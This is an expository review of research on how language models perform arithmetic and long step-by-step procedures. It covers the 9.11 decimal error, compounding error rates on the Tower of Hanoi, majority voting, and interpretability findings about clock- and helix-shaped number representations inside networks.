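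- Training gives each token one embedding, the list of numbers with which it enters the network. That list has to serve every context, so "9.11" carries associations with dates and software versions into arithmetic.
- Attention can only mix information already in the prompt, so the feed-forward parts have to produce the result. They can't multiply exactly, and training makes them store patterns of questions and answers instead.
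- Next-token prediction treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked product as two unrelated pieces of text, so nothing connects the explanation to the calculation.

Zhang restricts the argument to models without tools or written reasoning. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model can't execute a procedure by writing out the steps. Written instructions did guide execution when Claude Sonnet 4 scored perfectly on five-digit products.

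The second reason is the only one that comes with a proof of impossibility. Feed-forward parts are commonly built from units that output max(0, z), that is, z if it is positive and otherwise 0. A network of such units computes a function made of flat pieces, while the surface xy is curved everywhere, so the two can't agree for all real numbers. But a model multiplies strings of digits, and flat pieces can pass exactly through any finite set of points. For two bits, a single unit is enough:

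xy = max(0, x + y − 1)

Carrying takes two units. If s is the total of a column, a whole number from 0 to 19, then

c = max(0, s − 9) − max(0, s − 10)

is the carry, and s − 10c is the digit to write down. For 7 + 5, s is 12, so c is 3 − 2 = 1 and the digit is 2.

Li and colleagues state that multiplication is in TC⁰. They also prove that, with enough width and with precision that grows with log n, transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ in one pass. So for numbers of any given length, there are weights that compute each binary digit of the product in a single pass. Zhang cites Li and colleagues for the limit on transformers, but writes that multiplication lies outside TC⁰ because carrying is serial.

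Researchers have also built transformers that execute algorithms. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues published RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and feed-forward layers can do. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, without training. A transformer compiled this way can sort a list. Given 7, 2 and 5, one layer counts how many of the numbers are smaller than each (2, 0 and 1), and a later layer moves each number to the place given by its count. These networks are small and handle only short inputs from a fixed vocabulary, but they run the algorithm in one pass.

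The architecture therefore doesn't make execution impossible. The weaker claim that training on ordinary text seldom leads to such weights could still be true. Zhang accepts that transformers trained only on arithmetic can do much better, and offers one measurement for ordinary models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the activations during a calculation approach their final state gradually from layer to layer, which Zhang takes as a sign of pattern fitting. But a network that ran an algorithm one layer at a time would probably show the same gradual approach.

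The evidence for the third reason is that explanations and finished calculations form separate clusters in LLaMA-2's activations. A sentence beginning "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts" looks very different from "56 × 76 = 4256", so the two would probably fall into different clusters whether or not the model used one to produce the other. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the activations for the explanation and see whether the calculation changed.

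### What happens with 9.11

As evidence for the first reason, Zhang had LLaMA-2 continue "9.11 is a", and it suggested "day" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a" it suggested "number" and "decimal". But nothing in "9.11 is a" indicates that arithmetic is meant, so "day" is a sensible continuation. Models also often read 9.11 as three tokens, "9", "." and "11", as Ni explains. Those models have no single embedding for 9.11 that could carry the date, so the association must form later in the network, where the rest of the prompt can also have an effect.

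An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B supports this. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked the model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. It was always wrong in a question-and-answer format and always right in a plain format ending in "Answer:". The number tokens have the same embeddings in both formats, so the embeddings alone can't explain the error. When Sandoval copied one layer's attention output from the plain run into the question-and-answer run, the model answered correctly. Copying in the other direction made it answer incorrectly.

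This is a small result. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but with the same question and with randomness switched off, so the runs amount to little more than one observation per format. Of four other pairs of numbers, the model got three right in both formats, and for 10.9 and 10.11 the repair didn't work. Sandoval is also inconsistent about which parts of the layer matter, saying in one place that the repair needs all 32 attention heads and in another that any eight of the even-numbered heads are enough. Still, the model gave a wrong answer in one format to a question that the same weights could answer in another.

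Recent models seem to get the original example right. When the software company Opper tested Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on it, all four answered that 9.9 is larger. This is evidence against Ni, who still lists the mistake among the failures of leading models. It doesn't show that the models compare decimals reliably, because the example has been famous since 2024 and the right answer is now widely published online.

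Some models have overcorrected. In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. When 16x Eval, a service for comparing models, asked which *version* is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained the answer as if the numbers were decimals. A better test would use many lesser-known pairs, such as 6.8 and 6.13, and present each pair both as decimals and as versions.

### Whose ability is it?

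A person who multiplies 43 by 78 with pencil and paper writes down 3,010 and 344 and then adds them. The paper stores these numbers but doesn't multiply anything, and few teachers would say that a pupil who needs paper can't do long multiplication. Lewandowski and colleagues compare a language model's text to the pupil's paper. By the standard we apply to people, steps that a model writes for itself are its own work. If a tester supplies the plan, as Zhang did, the model gets credit only for carrying it out.

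An interpreter does the multiplying itself, as a calculator does, so on one view the ability belongs to the interpreter. On that view, a model that writes `43 * 78` has shown only that it recognises a multiplication, just as a cashier who can only key in prices doesn't know how to add. Without the tool, Zhang's three models went back to 0% on direct ten-digit products.

On the other view, the ability belongs to the whole system. *Agentic Large Language Models* connects this to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if the person consults it reliably. We say that an engineer calculated the load on a bridge even though software did the arithmetic. A network can also multiply even if none of its layers can do so alone, so it isn't obvious why the system should include the weights but not the interpreter. In some cases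 neither part has the ability alone. The Ramanujan Machine project, which tested models on symbolic mathematics, found integrals that neither language models nor algebra software could solve, but the software could solve them after a model had simplified them.

The kind of code also matters. Instead of using the built-in multiplication sign, a model could write a program that goes through the digits, multiplies them in pairs and keeps track of the carries. The model would then supply the procedure, and the interpreter would only run it. Zhang mentions models that do much better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solutions can be long lists of moves, when they write a program than when they list the moves. In Pavese's terms, such a program breaks the task into operations that the interpreter can perform, whether or not the model could perform them itself.

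Which view to take depends on what one wants to know. A company that buys a bookkeeping assistant should test the model and its tools together, including whether the model calls the tool when it needs to. Someone who wants to know what training has put into the weights has to test the model without tools. Comparing scores with and without tools shows how much the tools contribute. In the Ramanujan Machine tests, running Python sometimes raised weaker models' scores on altered problems by more than 30%, while the leading models gained little.

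Taking the tools away can be hard, because a commercial service may run code or hidden reasoning that the user never sees. Zhang relied on a prompt telling the models not to use tools or code. It is safer to use an interface that offers no tools and, for claims about a single pass, to switch off reasoning and allow only as many tokens as the answer needs.

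## How to read failures on long procedures

In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand. He had made a mistake at the 528th place that ruined the rest, and nobody noticed until the 1940s. Shanks knew how to calculate π but made a mistake in carrying out the procedure. A language model that gets a long calculation wrong may have done the same, or it may never have had the procedure, and the wrong answer looks much the same in both cases.

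### How small error rates add up

Suppose a procedure has N steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and any error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is p^N.

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles that number.

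| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

For an even chance with 10 discs, a player needs about 99.93% accuracy per move.

The formula also gives the number of steps a system can complete with probability s, which is ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

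The player in the 99% column is equally accurate on every move, yet goes from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding within five discs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning for the Tower of Hanoi, but attributes the sharp collapse to the puzzle passing a point where it exceeds the model's capacity to keep track of it. The formula contains no such point, and the fall looks sharp because the number of moves doubles with each disc.

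### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025) is the best-known study of these failures. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Checker Jumping, two groups of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a new order.

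Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones, at around eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. Near the size where accuracy fell, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, since the algorithm is in many textbooks and they probably knew it already. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it could take far more steps than the solution has.

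The position of the first illegal move also matters. With 10 discs it typically came at around move 100, but with 12 discs Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made one before move 50. If the model had a fixed chance of error on each move, adding two discs wouldn't make the first error come sooner. The model may have approached the larger puzzle differently.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three main objections:

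- **Output limits.** A move takes about 10 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 discs would not fit into the 64,000 tokens that the models could write. Some models broke off their lists, one of them with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures.
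- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, and it solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models they tested had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Gemini had little difficulty with that case, so the failure seems specific to particular models.

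Output limits explain much less. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before any real limit. He suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may explain the unfinished lists, but not illegal moves early in a list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position reached so far, and it still failed at about eight discs and above.

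The programs show that the models could state the procedure, but an interpreter would have run it. Tower of Hanoi programs are also common enough that a model could have recalled one. This result doesn't conflict with Apple's, because a model that can state the procedure but executes it unreliably would produce both. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether unreliable execution counts as a failure of reasoning.

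### Whether accuracy per step falls

Sinha and colleagues tried to measure execution alone. They gave models a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and the knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn.

Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models that answered without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86% chance, so its accuracy on individual turns was falling.

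To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They then checked whether the model updated the total correctly on turn 100, whatever total it started from. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

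Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or removing their old reasoning from the context may have helped. Telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably fix the problem, because the checking filled up the context and introduced new mistakes.

Reasoning also allowed models to add far more numbers in one turn. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six without it. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's about 99.8%.

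A score can drop as procedures get longer even if accuracy per step stays the same. In the randomly generated arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues, the share of steps that models completed before their first error fell from 89% to 28% as the procedures grew from 5 steps to 95. A constant error rate of 3.8% per step would produce a similar drop, from 89% to 26%, because longer procedures leave more room for an early error. For example, a first error at step 25 limits the score on a 95-step procedure to about 25%, but a five-step procedure ends before that error could occur. These figures are averages over several models, so some models may still have become less accurate along the way.

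Errors can also build up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits their data badly. They propose that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated noise crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. For q = 2 it simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares this with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100.

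| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulating noise barely affects accuracy on short tasks but lowers it quickly as tasks get longer, much like the collapse that Apple reported. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disc labels so that memorised solutions wouldn't help, and gave the model a simple rule for choosing which disc to move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve, which they take as evidence of accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

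The formula has two adjustable numbers, and a version in which noise grows more slowly fits about as well, so the results are better evidence for a gradual build-up of errors than for this particular cause. The one complete exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where its accuracy varied erratically as the numbers got longer. When the prompt made it work through the digits by a fixed method, its results followed the curve. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it had been using different methods for different lengths.

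### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are random, repeating each step and comparing the answers should remove nearly all of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and asked for each move separately. The software repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

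If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99.9% accuracy per move and a required lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has a 99.9% chance of success. Without voting, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The actual run had no errors.

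Two of the measurements behind this result are consistent with slips. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. And when the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. If the model had lacked the procedure for certain positions, it would have failed on them both times, and the vote would have confirmed the wrong move.

The errors weren't perfectly random. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Mistakes also clustered in answers that were too long or badly formatted, so the researchers discarded those answers.

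The model also had a lot of help. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the software stored the position and gave it to the model with the last move. For an even number of discs, a well-known rule needs only that information. If the smallest disc didn't move last, it goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle. If it did, the next move is the only legal move of another disc. Gemini was not given a strategy when it failed at eight discs in short stages, which may explain much of the difference.

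### Mistakes that repeat

Voting doesn't work on every puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a similar method on Checker Jumping and supplied a strategy that leads straight to the solution. Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces of each colour, but with 13 of each, the model never succeeded, even with voting.

The model got most steps right almost every time but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those steps, adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. The model had generally chosen the right move but then copied the board wrongly, usually by leaving one R out of a long row of Rs. Other models had trouble with different steps, so these steps aren't simply the hard part of the puzzle.

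The same step can also be easy or hard depending on where the model starts. With 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its worst step right half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé made use of this by having models predict eight moves ahead and comparing the overlapping predictions. With 13 pieces of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%.

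*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports another repeated mistake, found in tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to compute MD5, a function that mixes a text into a 128-bit fingerprint over 64 rounds. In the basic version, tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though some of these were development runs the researchers had aborted.

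Seven of the long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, apparently because the model had lost its place. Independent errors wouldn't keep hitting the same eight rounds, and the model must have had the procedure for them, because it had just completed rounds 32 to 39, which use the same operations.

A repeated mistake therefore doesn't prove that a procedure is missing. It can be, as with a model that fails repeatedly on the same sums because it looks only one column ahead when it adds. Presenting the problem differently can help distinguish these cases. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, but they haven't tried it. Numbering should help if o4-mini merely miscounts identical letters, but it wouldn't supply a missing rule.

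### Correcting a step and continuing

Suppose two systems add 200-digit numbers. One never carries, and the other misses 2% of carries. A random sum of this length has about 100 carries, so the first system almost always fails, and the second gets only about 13% of the sums right. Both look bad at addition if we check only their final answers.

The two systems are very different when scored column by column. The system that never carries gets about half the columns wrong, and if a tester corrects one column, it makes the same mistake at the next carry. The forgetful system gets about 1% of the columns wrong, and after a correction it will probably get the next carry right.

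Sinha and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they gave models clean histories, and the large models' near-perfect accuracy on turn 100 is good evidence that they could do the task. The tester has to make the correction because models seldom correct their own errors unprompted. When Panda and colleagues gave credit for a right answer anywhere in the output, rather than only for a right first answer, average accuracy rose by just 0.03 percentage points.

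The step that went wrong may be harder to identify in ordinary work than in a puzzle. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tests models on manuals with tens of thousands of interdependent rules and concludes that current benchmarks may overestimate how reliably models follow long procedures. A model that gives a wrong answer on these tests may have miscalculated, or may never have found the rule that applied. To tell which, a tester would need to see which rules the model used.

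People have the same weakness. A clerk who miscopies one figure in a thousand has only about a 36% chance of copying 1,023 figures without a mistake, the same chance as the player with 10 discs. Sinha and colleagues say that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, while the models they tested got worse. But they didn't test people, who also get tired and lose their place.

People who need a long calculation to be right don't rely on a single run either. D. F. Ferguson found Shanks's mistake by calculating π again with a different formula. Repeating Shanks's method might have caught a random slip, but it could also have gone wrong in the same place.

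## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic

A wrong sum can come from a slip, a shortcut or a missing procedure, and a tester who sees only the answer has to guess which. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the internal computations. They have done this most thoroughly for addition, where several methods give the same answers but would require different computations inside the network.

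### Reading a number out and changing it

To find out whether a network has computed the last digit of a sum by layer 20, a researcher records that layer's activations for a few thousand sums. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the digit from them. If the probe predicts accurately on new sums, the activations contain the digit in a form the probe can decode.

A probe may fail only because it is designed to detect the wrong structure. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe recovered almost nothing about the first digit of the answer to a three-digit sum, but a probe designed to detect digits arranged in a circle did well.

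A successful probe is only weak evidence that a network does addition, because a powerful enough probe could do the addition itself even if the network never added anything. An unrestricted map from activations to an algorithm has the same problem.

Some patterns found inside networks can also occur without one. Researchers had noticed that language models represent numbers in a way that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and many took this as a sign of arithmetical structure. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods in every system they examined, including a plain count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of text. Writers' preference for round numbers is probably enough to produce them. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a probe for the last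 digit scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and did no better than guessing on the LSTM. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit differ so much in other ways that they overlap with those of numbers with other last digits.

A network may not use a digit that a probe can read from its activations, so researchers also swap or remove those activations and see whether the answer changes. Swapping the activations that appear to encode the carry in Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers, but removing them hardly affected its sums.

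### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to solve nearly all the others.

They then worked out its method from the weights. The network turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. It combines the two angles with a school trigonometry formula,

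cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but it would barely separate neighbouring answers. With *k* = 1, the right answer to 60 + 70, 17, scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. If the five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

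The evidence that the network uses this method is unusually complete. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the output scores with the ones the formula predicts, the error on new sums fell to about a fifth of its original value.

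The same network had also memorised its training sums. Early in training it got those right and failed on the rest. The circles grew gradually while the memorised answers were still there, and training, which penalised large weights, removed those answers only later. For a while the network contained both memorised answers and a method for computing them, so there would have been no single answer to which of the two it "really" used.

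Networks can learn different methods for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which the mechanism varied with the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the circles emerge from random starting weights in a simpler network without attention.

### Carrying in small transformers

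Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, looked for the schoolbook method in two-layer transformers. The models were trained on three-digit sums, with each digit as a separate token, until they made no mistakes. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and separates totals of ten or more from the rest. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right, which shows whether to carry, and the last feed-forward part adds the carried one.

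If that is correct, removing the last feed-forward part should stop the network from carrying, and it did. In sums without carries, at least 90% of the digits in each position were still right. Where a digit needed a carried one, at most 14% were right, and adding one to the network's digit corrected between 86% and 100% of them. The networks in this experiment therefore depended on the part that Kruthoff had identified.

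But they could not add longer numbers unless the training included at least a few longer sums. Kruthoff admits in a footnote that "algorithm" is therefore not strictly the right word.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, studied 44 small transformers that add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits and write the answer from left to right. An earlier one-layer model got about 1% of five-digit sums wrong, typically those with long chains of carries, such as 77,778 + 22,222. Two-layer models solved these sums too. They first sort the columns into those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to nine, where the carry is still undecided.

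In 44,444 + 55,556, only the units column is certain to carry from its own digits. The digits in every other column sum to 9, so each of those columns carries only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. The carry from the units therefore passes through every column, and the answer begins with 1. The model computes all this before it writes that first digit, whereas Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 appear to look mainly one column ahead.

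Quirke and colleagues replaced the output of each component in one five-digit model with its average and recorded which digits the model then got wrong. The model needed only 36 components, counting each attention head or feed-forward part separately at each position in the text. All fifteen two-layer addition models they examined contained the same subtasks. Most were more than 99.999% accurate, and several made no mistakes in a test scaled to a million sums. The 14-digit model was the worst, with 199 mistakes per million.

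Memorisation can't explain these scores, because there are 10 billion five-digit sums and a training run used at most about 4 million. But the researchers added sums with long carry chains to the training data, which ordinary text would not supply, and they trained a separate model for each number of digits.

### Helix or heuristics

Language models are trained on much more than sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three fairly small models add two numbers from 0 to 99 in a single pass. Of the 10,000 possible sums, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

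They propose that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase gives the size of the number, and the position around it gives the remainder after division by a period *T*. The models use the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 at once, so nine quantities describe a number *a*: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each period.

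In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock method, a name other researchers had given to the modular-addition algorithm.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then changed its activations to represent the original number. Using the real activations for the original number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Using only the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial instead of a helix raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect. This control matters because a shape flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order would not be evidence for a helix.

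GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts with only about 1% of the neurons in its feed-forward parts. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with values from simple periodic formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helices for *a* and *b* go in and the helix for *a* + *b* comes out, but they could not isolate the step that performs the addition. They suppose that it uses trigonometric formulas like the one in the modular network. The evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

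A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that these models do arithmetic without a real algorithm. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a certain number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern a little more likely, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

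They report that the components they identified account for 96% of the model's performance on problems it normally gets right, and that about 200 neurons per layer are enough within the later layers. These figures show which parts matter, but not whether "heuristics" is a good description of what they do. Two other results are more relevant to that question. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by 29 points on average, from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems.

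The researchers acknowledge that they came up with the types themselves. They counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%, so a matching neuron could also be doing something else.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when a result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of a circle with period 5 in the other. Enough of these heuristics together can also determine an answer. For example, a number between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158. The modular-addition network also adds up partial scores for each possible answer, and its method is clearly an algorithm.

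Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found some support for combining the accounts. They looked in Llama 3 8B for separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. When they copied the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573. Such swaps produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds, and less often in the much larger Llama 3 70B. Many of the neurons that looked like heuristics were in the group for the digit they concerned. For instance, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group.

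This last comparison was small and informal. The groups were also large, with an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer belonging to one of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar division, in which one pathway estimates the size of a sum and another computes its last digit.

There is still a factual disagreement about coverage, because an algorithm for remainders has to work for every number, while a set of memorised rules can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps, where some neurons did not respond to problems that fit their pattern. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons were still present but supported the right answer slightly less. The network may therefore have a real method that it carries out imperfectly.

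### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. If a model had only memorised rules for sums, there would be little reason to expect those rules to help with calendar questions.

When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass. It also represents the months in a circle, which a probe finds where the prompt mentions August. Small networks are known to add on circles, but this model doesn't get its answer by going halfway round from August.

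The researchers located the addition by swapping activations between prompts. When they replaced only the starting month or only the number of months just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, the model gave the answer for the new combination more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the resulting month had begun to work, so the model had evidently combined the two inputs there. The answer's place on the circle of months became readable only in layers 22 to 25.

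They then swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. The same kind of swap worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. In the other direction, "six months after August" made an addition prompt produce 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month. (For some reason, the swap also made the answer plus 100 more likely, so the model sometimes gave 114. Counting these, the swap worked in over 60% of cases.)

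This explains some of the model's mistakes. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers transferred its activations from that question to an addition prompt, it answered 30, the correct sum. Among transfers from month questions the model had answered wrongly, 63% produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

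The addition itself depends largely on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer lowered accuracy only to 86%, mainly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons cannot do a sum on their own, because the rest of the network still has to bring in the inputs and produce the answer. The calendar questions rely on subsets of the same neurons, plus one extra neuron for hours.

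Each neuron works mainly with one period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its research, works through 6 + 8 for periods 2, 5 and 10. The table adds period 100.

| Period | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Their sum becomes | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° |
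| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 36° |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3.6° |

On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. The first three rows therefore narrow the answer to numbers ending in 4, such as 4, 14 and 24. Only the larger circles can pick out 14 from these, but they are imprecise because 13 and 15 are so close to it. The smaller circles rule out 13 and 15. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons for odd and even, the model began to give more weight to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

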